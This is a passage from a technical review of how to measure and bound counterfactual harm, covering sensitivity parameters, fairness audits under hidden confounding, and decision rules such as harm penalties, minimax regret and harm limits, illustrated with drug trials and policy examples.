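Straitouri and colleagues used two datasets of people's choices about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, such as "bear" and "oven". In the first, 145 people made 32,431 choices without help. In the second, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices from shortlists produced by the image classifier VGG19. Under the stronger assumption, every software setting that removed any labels caused some harm. On the hardest photographs, the settings that gave the highest accuracy also exceeded a 1% limit on harm. On easier photographs, there was little conflict between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

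Under the weaker assumption, the upper bound on harm for VGG19 on the hardest photographs was about 23% at every setting, so a developer who relied on it could not show that any setting kept harm below 5%. One setting keeps all 16 labels on the list, so users are effectively working alone and the true harm is zero. The bound is still about 23% there because the formula gives the users' ordinary error rate.

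Part of this gap is avoidable. The proof uses the weaker assumption only to substitute users' error rate without the shortlist for their unknown error rate with it. Once people have tried the software, as they had with VGG19, a developer can use the measured error rate with the shortlist and drop the assumption. The lower bound also holds without the assumption, because a user certainly fails if the correct label is missing from the shortlist.

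Straitouri and colleagues also could not check the weaker assumption in full detail, because they had too few choices per image. They instead grouped images with the same correct label and similar difficulty. Within these groups, people did better with shorter lists unless the task was too easy. A shorter list could still mislead people about particular images, for instance by leaving only the correct label and one that looks very similar.

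### The aripiprazole dose model

Richens and colleagues apply their measure of harm to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a dose of zero as the default. They calculate that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Separately, they subtract 100 times the expected harm from the expected effect, which lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day.

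Their dose model comes from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomised trials. The average benefit peaked at 10.4 points on a scale of psychiatric symptoms, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 13.3. A 2% loss of that benefit is about 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

In the model of Richens and colleagues, a patient's improvement on dose a is

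θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) + ε,

where f is a fixed curve that makes the benefit level off at higher doses. The numbers θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly and determine the drug's effect, while ε covers everything else that influences the patient's symptoms. A trial reveals the spread of improvements at each dose, but cannot show whether a given patient would have had the same ε at another dose.

Appendix J of their paper assumes that all the noise stays the same. At a dose of zero the first two terms vanish, so the improvement is just ε. Subtracting this from the improvement on the drug cancels ε, so the drug harms a patient only if θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) is negative. With the appendix's parameters, that sum averages 10.4 points at the most effective dose, with a standard deviation of about 4. Only about 0.4% of patients would be worse off, and the average harm over all patients would be about 0.005 points. The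 90% reduction therefore removes less than 0.005 points of harm and lowers the benefit by 0.2 points.

The result depends heavily on holding ε fixed across doses. Within the trials' treatment groups, patients' improvements had standard deviations of 18 to 28.5 points, much larger than the drug's average effect. If ε instead had a standard deviation of 25 and took an independent value at each dose, the model's predictions for each dose would stay the same. But 39% of patients would be worse off on the most effective dose than on none, and the average harm would be about 9.6 points. Lowering the dose to about 16.3 mg, which gives up 2% of the effect, would then slightly increase the harm instead of reducing it by 90%.

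Complete independence is implausible because the severity of a patient's illness, for example, would affect improvement at any dose. Perfect agreement is also hard to defend because a bereavement or a missed appointment might occur under one dose and not another. The next section considers intermediate degrees of dependence.

Another problem is that Richens and colleagues use the random effects θ₁ and θ₂ to describe how the response differs between patients, whereas in Crippa and Orsini's analysis they describe how the average response differs between trials. Five trials could have very similar averages even if the drug helped some patients greatly and made others worse, so the variation between trials may be a poor guide to how many patients the drug harms.

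The appendix simplifies the model by replacing the separate variation in θ₁ and θ₂ with a single noise value that has the same spread at each dose. This does not affect the harm when the default is zero, but it would if the default were another dose. For a change from 10 to 20 mg a day, the average harm is about 0.21 points with the single value and 0.27 with separate ones, although the two versions predict the same outcomes at every dose.

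A trial that switched each patient between the drug and a placebo several times would provide better evidence. If the illness stayed stable and the effects of one period did not carry over into the next, the trial could show whether some patients consistently do worse on the drug. It would still not show how a patient would have fared without the drug during a period when they took it.

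## Sensitivity analysis

In the aripiprazole model, the drug leaves 0.4% of patients worse off if all other influences on their symptoms stay the same at every dose, and 39% if those influences are unrelated from one dose to another. The true figure is probably in between. Sensitivity analysis replaces such an assumption with a sensitivity parameter, a number for how far the assumption may fail. The analyst recalculates the answer for a range of parameter values and reports those at which the conclusion changes.

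Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace the method to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They describe its usual form, for average effects, in four steps:

1. Choose how strongly a hidden factor influences the treatment, the outcome or both.
2. Estimate the effect on the assumption that this strength is correct.
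3. Try other strengths, and note the one at which the estimate becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero.
4. Ask an expert whether a hidden factor could plausibly be that strong.

The analyst does not have to say how likely each strength is, so the result, unlike the COMPAS intervals, does not depend on a prior.

A sensitivity analysis for the fraction harmed may need two parameters. The first limits the amount of unmeasured confounding and is unnecessary in a randomised trial. The second describes cross-world dependence, which is how a person's outcome under treatment relates to the outcome the same person would have without it. Data from trials and records can only bound this dependence.

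### The correlation between a patient's two outcomes

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use the correlation r between Y0 and Y1 as the parameter for cross-world dependence. Their formula is

fraction harmed = P(Y0=1) × P(Y1=0) − r × SD(Y0) × SD(Y1),

where SD is the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)) for an outcome with probability p. With recovery rates of 50% untreated and 80% treated, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.4, so the fraction harmed is 0.1 − 0.2r. It must lie between 0 and 0.2, so r must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

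| r | Fraction harmed | Recovery on the drug among patients who would recover untreated | Recovery on the drug among all other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Independence corresponds to r = 0 and monotonicity to r = 0.5. Claiming that the drug harms at most 5% of patients means claiming that r is at least 0.25. An expert who thinks that r is at most 0.4 must accept that the drug harms at least 2% of patients, although it raises recovery by 30 points.

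Wu, Ding and colleagues expect that experienced practitioners can give a rough range for r. That may be optimistic, because a correlation of 0.5 sounds moderate but is the highest possible value here and means that the drug harms nobody. The last two columns of the table are easier to discuss with a doctor, who might have a view on whether the drug works for 90% of the patients who would recover anyway.

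### What could support a correlation of 0.25

As the previous section explained, unrecorded good health usually makes r positive, though a vigorous immune system could make it negative. If r is at least zero, the fraction harmed is at most 10%. This is half the upper bound from the trial alone, but assuming that r is at least zero doesn't lower the bound to 5%.

Recorded characteristics can explain part of the correlation between patients' outcomes with and without the drug. In an earlier example, half of the patients recover 90% of the time with or without the drug, and the drug raises recovery in the other half from 10% to 70%. The first half does better in both cases, and this difference alone produces a correlation of 0.2. If r is not negative within either half, the drug harms at most 6% of patients. A correlation of about 0.09 within each half would lower this maximum to 5%.

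Other data can count against the claim. The genetic marker showed that the drug harmed at least 10% of patients, so r could not be above zero. The records from when the drug was on sale showed that it harmed at least 5%, so r could not be above 0.25.

*Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) estimates the dependence by comparing subgroups. It assumes that the drug's success rate among patients who would recover untreated is the same in every subgroup, and likewise for patients who would not. Suppose two equal-sized groups have recovery rates of 40% and 60% without the drug, and 78% and 82% with it. The second group has 20 percentage points more patients who would recover untreated, and its recovery rate on the drug is 4 points higher. The drug's success rate must therefore be 4/20, or 20 percentage points, higher among such patients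 than among the rest. The two rates are 90% and 70%, which makes r equal to 0.25 and the fraction harmed exactly 5%.

The paper adds separate sensitivity parameters for this assumption, which measure how far each subgroup's success rates differ from the overall ones. Most choices of subgroup should violate the assumption only weakly, according to the paper, but in this example even a weak violation would change the answer. If the drug worked 4 percentage points better in the healthier group for both kinds of patient, that would explain the whole difference between 78% and 82%. The correlation would then be almost zero and the fraction harmed almost 10%.

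For a stable illness, a switching trial like the one suggested for aripiprazole could measure the part of r that comes from lasting traits. This method doesn't work when the outcome is death.

Wu, Ding and colleagues applied their formula to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors insert a tube into the artery leading to the lungs. Of the 5,735 intensive care patients in their data, 2,184 had the procedure. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, it appeared to lower 30-day survival by 5.5 percentage points. The share of patients harmed was bounded between 7.4% and 29%, and assuming a positive correlation lowered the upper bound to 20.7%. Based on the slope they report, the correlation would have to be about 0.57 for the procedure to harm at most 10% of patients.

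### Outcomes on a scale

If both outcomes follow bell curves, the share of patients worse off depends on the average effect and on how much the effect varies between patients. Wu, Ding and colleagues give the variance of the individual effects as

SD(Y1)² + SD(Y0)² − 2r × SD(Y1) × SD(Y0).

The same kind of calculation gives values in the middle of the range for aripiprazole. As before, the drug's average effect is 10.4 points, and other influences on a patient's symptoms have a standard deviation of 25 points.

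| Correlation of the other influences between the two doses | Share worse off | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.005 points |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 0.05 points |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 34% | 5.7 points |
| 0 | 39% | 9.6 points |

The average harm is ten times as large at a correlation of 0.99 as at a correlation of 1. The conclusion that the drug does almost no harm therefore holds only if the correlation is almost exactly 1.

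For outcomes that do not follow a bell curve, *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) uses the correlation between ranks. In its model, a share ρ of people keep the same rank under both actions, and everyone else's two ranks are unrelated. In the previous section's health-scale example, 16% of people are worse off if everyone keeps their rank and 33% if nobody does, so about 24% are worse off when ρ = 0.5.

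### Limits on unmeasured confounding

The catheter figures also assume that the 72 recorded characteristics account for all the confounding. Doctors may have used the procedure on patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody wrote down. Varying r does not allow for these unrecorded differences, which need a separate parameter.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a limit, Γ, on how much the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same recorded features. If Γ is 2, one of them can have at most twice the odds of the other. The marginal sensitivity model, introduced by Zhiqiang Tan in 2006, instead compares each person with the average for their record. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, give a version equivalent to

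1/Γ ≤ odds(A=1 | x, u) / odds(A=1 | x) ≤ Γ,

where x stands for the recorded features and u for the hidden factor. In both models, Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, but larger values are not interchangeable. With Γ = 2 in Tan's model, one person can have twice the average odds and another half, a fourfold difference that Rosenbaum's model would allow only at Γ = 4.

Suppose the recovery rates of 50% without the drug and 80% with it came from records instead of a trial, and half of the patients chose the drug. Tan's model implies that any outcome of a given action is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among patients who chose the drug as among those who did not. Of the people who took the drug, 20% did not recover, so if Γ is 2, 10% to 40% of the others would not have recovered on it, and 60% to 90% would have. Averaging this with the 80% among people who took it gives a recovery rate of 70%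 to 85% if the whole population took the drug. The same reasoning gives 37.5% to 62.5% if nobody did.

| Γ | Recovery if everyone took the drug | Recovery if nobody did | Average effect, in points | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 0–20% |
| 1.5 | 75–83% | 42–58% | 17 to 42 | 0–25% |
| 2 | 70–85% | 37.5–62.5% | 7.5 to 47.5 | 0–30% |
| 2.5 | 65–86% | 35–65% | 0 to 51 | 0–35% |

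The conclusion that the drug works on average holds until Γ reaches 2.5. The fraction harmed is known only to lie within an interval, even in the top row, where there is no confounding. Narrowing that interval would require an assumption about r or further data.

These bounds allow for a hidden factor that determines the outcome completely, because Γ limits only its link with treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from Booking.com, explains that other methods also limit the factor's link with the outcome. Analysts who can defend both limits get narrower intervals. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) bounds the shares helped and harmed directly under hidden confounding. The share helped minus the share harmed must equal the average effect, so the paper then excludes combinations of the two shares that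 conflict with the possible values of that effect.

Recent work has made sensitivity analysis easier. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) treats Rosenbaum's and Tan's models as special cases of one general model. In *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, Zhang and Small (2026) describe a method for readers who have only a published estimate and its confidence interval.

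### Hidden confounding in fairness audits

Kilbertus and colleagues tested how far hidden confounding could undermine a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. They used the law students' data again, with a predictor like the earlier Level 3 one. Its inputs are the parts of each student's grades and exam score that remain after the model subtracts the effects of their causes. The model assumes that these two remainders are independent, but a hidden factor such as family income could make them correlated. The model's estimate of how grades affect exam scores would then be wrong, and some of the effect of race would remain in the predictor's inputs.

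To measure the damage, they assumed a correlation between the remainders, refitted the model and generated each student's scores under a different race. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, then changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9. They suspect that a small error in the model's form caused the early rise and that numerical instability caused a further rise above 0.9. In a second experiment, they used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from three measures of satisfaction at work. They searched for the most damaging combination of three correlations and found a similar pattern.

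In both experiments, the fair predictor scored better than two ordinary ones at every level of confounding. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions differed from the fair predictor's, not by how much they changed with race. The analysis represents confounding by varying the correlation between different features of the same student. It never tests the cross-world assumption that each student keeps the same remainders under every race, so it would miss the executive-pay problem, in which a lead in one group becomes a deficit in the other.

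Schröder and colleagues bound the direct, indirect and spurious effects. These effects are identifiable from data when there is no hidden confounding, so the bounds require only one parameter, a limit on confounding. They allow for hidden factors that link the protected attribute to the decision, to intermediate variables such as criminal history, or to background features. They break each effect into parts that each involve one action and bound each part with a generalised version of Tan's model. Then they train a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case effects below a chosen threshold.

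In one simulation with hidden confounding, the bounds, averaged over five runs, were:

| Neural network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Trained to be fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The third network should do best on this test, since its training penalised these same bounds. A more useful check used simulated data with known effects, and the bounds contained the true values as long as Γ was large enough. Schröder and colleagues also used a survey of American inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true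 effects in the survey data, so this result cannot show that the chosen Γ was large enough.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, wanted to compare how often patients of different races received Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, among those who would have died without it. Records from before the drug became available show how often patients with given characteristics died untreated. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of those 50 must be among the 90, so the treatment rate among the 90 is between 44% and 56%.

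COVID-19 outpatients rarely die, so this reasoning alone gave useless bounds for Paxlovid. Byun and colleagues therefore added a parameter, γ, that limits the ratio between the treatment rates of patients with the same record who would survive untreated and those who would die untreated. Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to receive the drug than comparable white patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. The analysis also assumes that the risk of death for patients with a given record stayed the same after the drug arrived, but a new variant could have changed that risk.

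### Errors in the data

Confounding is not the only assumption that an auditor can vary. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods, and looked for three problems:

- The recorded outcome is a stand-in for the one that matters, as when a conviction stands in for a crime.
- Part of the population is missing, such as loan applicants whom the bank rejected.
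- The organisation's other policies affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data to have equal error rates across groups. When they allowed up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the upper bound on the gap in error rates rose to its maximum possible value.

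Equal decision rates were the most robust measure in the tests, and measures of how often a prediction proves correct were the most fragile. This is because, if 5% of a group is missing, the group's approval rate can change by at most five points. But if only 5% of a group reoffends and 5% of the records may be wrong, the error rate among true reoffenders could be almost anything. The results show that an auditor can get a meaningless answer even from a measure that is not counterfactual. They do not show how fragile counterfactual fairness is, because most of the measures tested are not counterfactual.

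Fawkes and colleagues warn that a sensitivity analysis can give false reassurance. In one of their examples, removing a single arrow from the causal diagram turned a range for an error rate into an exact figure, no matter how much error the records contained. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which most affect the result.

### Justifying the range

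*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit in which a finding of non-compliance held at every strength of confounding from 0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 0.21, well above the compliance threshold of 0.05. This result is persuasive only if there is reason to think no hidden factor is stronger than 1.5.

Experts may struggle to say which values of a sensitivity parameter are plausible. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) argues that analysts define some parameters on an unintelligible scale. Its example is an odds ratio of 1.01 between the blood pressure a patient would have under a given action and whether the patient takes blood-pressure drugs, and few doctors could say whether that value is plausible.

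Benchmarking makes a hidden factor's strength easier to judge by comparing it with that of a recorded factor. Byun and colleagues left diabetes out of the patients' records and measured how much it changed the chance of receiving Paxlovid. The ratio was at most 1.09, below the 1.11 needed to explain the gap between Black and white patients and the 1.21 needed for the gap between Black and Asian patients. A hidden factor would therefore have to matter more than diabetes to explain either gap. The margin for the gap with white patients is small, however. Two hidden factors as strong as diabetes could together produce a ratio of up to 1.09 × 1.09, or about 1.19, which could explain that gap but not the one with Asian patients.

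A benchmark for one outcome may also be wrong for another. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from ordinary records with the results of an experiment on the same software feature. The estimates matched the experiment for general device performance but not for the kind of performance the feature targeted. The paper suggests that a hidden factor may have confounded only the feature's relationship with the targeted performance.

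Benchmarking works for confounding because a hidden confounder is the same sort of thing as a recorded one, and recording every confounder would remove the problem. Cross-world dependence can remain even when everything about the patients before treatment is recorded, because later chance events may affect one potential outcome and not the other. An analyst can calculate how much correlation age or diabetes creates between Y0 and Y1, as with the two halves of patients above, but this does not show whether the correlation among patients of the same age and health is positive or negative. A later trial can show that an analyst set Γ too low, but an ordinary trial can rarely determine r.

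## Making decisions when only bounds are known

A hospital deciding whether to use a drug that raises survival from 50% to 80% may know only that the drug harms between 0 and 20% of patients. It can often ignore this uncertainty. If it only wants to maximize the number of survivors, the two survival rates are enough. If it also gives extra weight to harm, the exact share harmed still doesn't matter when the hospital would make the same choice at both ends of the range. It needs a rule for acting on the range only when those choices differ.

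### Losses that a trial can evaluate

A loss function gives a number to each result of a decision, with higher numbers for worse results. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study losses that depend on all of a person's potential outcomes, including those under options nobody chose. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, treatment is as good as random and every option has some chance of being used. They prove that data then identify the difference in expected loss between any two policies exactly when the loss has the form

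loss of decision d = w₀(d, Y0) + w₁(d, Y1) + c(Y0, Y1).

Koch and Imai call losses of this form additive. Each w term involves only one potential outcome, so a trial can estimate its average. The last term may combine the two outcomes in any way, but it is the same for every decision, so it cancels when decisions are compared. If the last term is zero, data identify each policy's expected loss as well as the differences between policies.

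A penalty for harm does not fit this form. Suppose that a death costs 1, and that a death the drug caused costs a further λ. The loss from treating a patient is

(1 − Y1) + λ × Y0 × (1 − Y1) = 1 − Y1 + λY0 − λY0Y1,

and the loss from not treating is 1 − Y0. The product Y0Y1 appears only in the loss from treating, so it cannot be part of the last term. Its average is the share of patients who are "always well", which the trial places only between 30% and 50%.

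A penalty for unnecessary treatment does fit. If the penalty for treating someone who would have survived anyway is k, the average penalty for treating everyone is k × P(Y0=1), or 0.5k. The penalty is the same for patients whom the drug kills and patients who would survive either way.

Koch and Imai prove that, with only two options, every additive loss leads to the same decisions as some loss that depends only on what actually happens. For example, adding k to the loss for each unnecessary treatment has the same effect as subtracting k for each patient who survives untreated. They also show that an additive loss doesn't always have such an equivalent when there are more than two options.

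They use the example of a judge who can release a defendant before trial, order supervision or order detention, which they assume prevents all crime. Suppose that a crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 2. Detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released costs a further 4. Two cities differ only in how released defendants behave:

| | Release | Supervision | Detention |
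|---|---|---|---|
| First city: defendants who commit no crime | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| First city: expected loss | 4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Second city: defendants who commit no crime | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Second city: expected loss | 9 | 3 | 2.4 |

Supervision is best in the first city and detention in the second. No single loss based on actual outcomes could rank these two options differently in the two cities, because each option has the same crime rate in both cities. The extra penalty for needless detention is still additive, since calculating it requires only the crime rate among released defendants. A penalty for releasing someone whose crime supervision would have prevented is not additive, because it depends on how the same person would behave under two options.

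Koch and Imai also give a procedure that solves a set of linear equations to check whether a loss is additive. It needs no data, so an analyst can use it before a trial begins.

### The argument for penalising harm

Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise utility minus λ times the counterfactual harm, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. They call an action "strictly harmful" if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An agent with any positive λ never takes such an action. In the opening example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available.

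They then consider objectives that depend only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. For every such objective, they prove, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it can lead to strictly harmful actions. The theorem has these premises:

- Harm is the loss compared with what would have happened under a default action.
- The agent has at least two other actions. For any two of the three, the best outcome of one is better for the user than the worst outcome of the other, so the choice of action alone does not determine how well off the user is.
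- The change can alter how actions produce outcomes. The agent may retrain afterwards, but keeps its old objective.
- There is no unmeasured confounding.

To see why the result is plausible, suppose designers penalise deaths on treatment 2 more heavily than deaths on treatment 1, so the agent chooses treatment 1. The population then changes so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients, while treatment 2 has no effect when it fails. Both treatments still save 80% of patients, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful.

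The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, not that one is likely. Richens and colleagues also give the harm-averse agent a large advantage by assuming that it knows the causal model of the new environment. With only new survival records, it could not tell that the drugs had swapped roles. Replacing the objective therefore doesn't solve the problem unless the agent also has a source of causal knowledge.

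Their example of an AI investment assistant shows the effect of a harm penalty when such knowledge is available. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80.

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. One that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return. With these figures, it makes the $10 trade if λ is above about 12 and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20. The example assumes that the assistant's actions don't affect the market, so the return Alice would otherwise have earned is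 easy to calculate, unlike patients' missing outcomes.

### The argument for counting only outcomes

Dawid and Senn (2023) argue in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that a doctor should choose the treatment with the best chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows about the patient. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. They also doubt that potential outcomes exist. They think the idea that a patient has a fixed outcome under each treatment makes sense only in a fully deterministic world, and that even there nobody would have the information to use it.

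Dawid and Senn show what can go wrong with other rules using the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, for whom the combined data imply that the drug saves 49% and kills 21%. A doctor who weights harm three times as heavily as benefit would compare 63 (3 × 21) with 49 and withhold the drug. Then 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could call this ethical.

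For the two treatments that trial results cannot distinguish, Richens and colleagues recommend treatment 1, while Dawid and Senn's rule ranks them equally. Both treatments save 80% of patients, so the objection about lost lives does not apply. A doctor who knows how the treatments work can therefore choose the less harmful one without saving fewer patients. With only the trial results, though, a harm-averse doctor would have no reason to prefer either, because the bounds on harm are 0 to 20% for both.

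The two views conflict when the less harmful drug saves fewer people. If λ is 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the rule of Richens and colleagues would favour a harmless drug that saves 75% of patients and scores 0.75. Among 1,000 patients, 50 more would die with the harmless drug than with treatment 2, but it would not kill the 100 people who die from treatment 2 and would have lived without it. The two views differ on whether a death caused by treatment is worse than a death from disease, and data cannot settle that question.

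Some critics think preferences of this kind are irrational. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1-in-6 chance of death and the other with a 1-in-7 chance. Suppose a life saved by choosing the safer game counts only half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. If the two games' outcomes are independent, the more dangerous game ranks higher.

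Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers are reasonable in another setting, where a judge might accept a slightly higher rate of rearrest to avoid imposing bail on people whom it would push into crime. Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The same preferences can violate the axioms if one looks only at actual outcomes.

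One possible violation is a cycle. Two-thirds of patients might do better on drug A than on B, two-thirds better on B than on C, and two-thirds better on C than on A. A doctor who compares the drugs in pairs and always rejects the one that would leave more patients worse off could never settle on a drug. Measuring harm against one fixed default avoids this problem because each drug then has a single score. However, consistency is a weak requirement, since even the preference for the more dangerous game of roulette can be consistent, and that preference is bad for anyone who wants to live.

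### Rules for acting on a range

Penalising harm still requires choosing a value for λ and deciding how to handle h, the unknown fraction harmed. If utility equals survival, treating everyone scores 0.8 − λh and treating nobody scores 0.5, so treating everyone is better when λh is below 0.3.

The most cautious approach is to assume that h is at its upper bound of 0.2. The hospital then treats if λ is below 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, that is, if it counts a death caused by the drug as less than 2.5 deaths from the disease. If the hospital knew that h was 0.1, as for treatment 2, the limit would be 0.3/0.1 = 3. If it knew that h was 0, it would treat whatever the value of λ.

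Suppose λ is 2. The cautious hospital withholds the drug, and survival stays at 50% instead of rising to 80%, so 300 more patients die per 1,000. If the drug is treatment 1, withholding it prevents no harm. If it is treatment 2, withholding it is a mistake even by the hospital's own standard, because treating scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 and withholding scores 0.5. Withholding is right only if the drug harms more than 15% of patients.

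Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, compare this approach with minimising the largest regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the score of the best policy for the true value of h. With λ at 2, the largest regret from treating everyone is 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, when h is 0.2. The largest regret from treating nobody is 0.3, when h is 0. The hospital should therefore treat, and the same is true for any λ below 3.

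The worst case also depends on the policy used for comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that measuring losses against a policy of treating everyone leads to more treatment than measuring them against a policy of treating nobody. For this drug the difference is extreme:

| Rule | Treat if λ is below |
|---|---|
| Minimise the worst loss compared with treating nobody | 1.5 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 3 |
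| Minimise the worst loss compared with treating everyone | No limit |

The first row is the same as penalising the upper bound on harm. The last row has no limit because the drug might harm nobody, in which case withholding it loses 0.3 compared with treating everyone. An analyst who reports only that a decision is "robust to the worst case" omits which criterion was used, and a different criterion can reverse the decision.

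The regret rule gives the same limit as setting h to 0.1, the middle of its range. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the midpoint for outcomes with several ordered levels, where the unknown quantity is the chance of benefit. The midpoint matters because the rule balances the largest possible mistake in each direction, not because the midpoint is an estimate of the true value.

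Ben-Michael and colleagues note that choosing at random can reduce the largest regret further. When λ is 2, treating a random three-quarters of patients limits the largest regret to 0.075, compared with 0.1 for treating everyone. Many hospitals would find it hard to justify random selection to the patients left untreated.

An application to right heart catheterisation uses rules based on each patient's estimated chance of surviving for two months. When harm and benefit have equal weight, the procedure is recommended for patients with a chance below 50%, unless they have a do-not-resuscitate order. As the weight on harm rises towards twice the weight on benefit, the worst-case rule recommends it for fewer patients, and eventually none. In a related analysis with more clinical variables, a policy that treated almost nobody could fail to help up to 25% of patients, while one that treated almost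 everyone could harm up to 30%. The regret rule changed less as the weight on harm increased.

### Limits on harm

A hospital can set a limit on the share of patients harmed, instead of choosing λ, and save as many people as possible within that limit. Suppose the limit is 5% of all patients. The drug may harm up to 20% of the people who take it, so the hospital can treat only a random quarter of its patients, and overall survival is 57.5%. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that patients' outcomes with and without treatment are not negatively correlated. As the sensitivity analysis showed, this assumption lowers the upper bound on harm to 10% of the people treated, so the hospital can treat half of its patients and survival is 65%.

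Information about patients can be more useful than this assumption. In the earlier example, a drug raises survival in one half of the patients, leaves it unchanged in the other, and can harm at most 10% of either half. If the hospital treats only the half whose survival rises, it harms at most 5% of all patients, and overall survival is still 80%.

Li and colleagues tested their method on records of 2,570 people from studies of a job-training programme. They simulated each person's outcomes with and without training, so they knew that training everyone would harm 252 people. They allowed a policy to harm at most 50.

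| Policy | Net gain in good outcomes | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on harm | 584 | 114 |
| Limit of 50, assuming no negative correlation | 237 | 43 |
| Limit of 50, without that assumption | 114 | 17 |

The most cautious policy harmed only 17 people because it had to keep the upper bound on harm below 50, rather than the true number harmed. Compared with the policy without a limit, it harmed 97 fewer people but helped about 567 fewer. Making the assumption about correlation recovered some of the lost benefit. The assumption was true in this test because the simulation drew each person's two outcomes separately, but nobody could confirm it in a real programme.

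Li and colleagues also tried an objective common in advertising, which counts successes only among people who receive the treatment. Choosing whom to treat with this objective harmed 251 of the 252 people who could be harmed. Dawid and Senn's rule would avoid much of this harm without using counterfactuals, because it also counts the people who do well without treatment.

Estimated bounds contain sampling error, so a policy that appears to meet a limit on harm may exceed it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) aims to account for this error by guaranteeing a limit on the probability of harm, taken over both the data used to choose the policy and the next patient. The paper points out that treating a random 5% of patients would meet a 5% limit without any data. A guarantee is therefore useful only if the policy also helps many people.

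*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) considers how to improve an existing policy when there are several treatments. It gives conditions under which the best approach is to rank groups of patients by a priority score and move each group directly to its best treatment. In a reanalysis of the I-SPY2 breast cancer trial, accounting for worst-case harm could change which combinations of treatment and patient group seemed less worth testing further.

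### Harm penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. Designers commonly penalise unsafe events such as collisions and raise the penalty until the agent is safe enough. This fails if some collisions are unavoidable, because the penalty keeps rising and disrupts learning.

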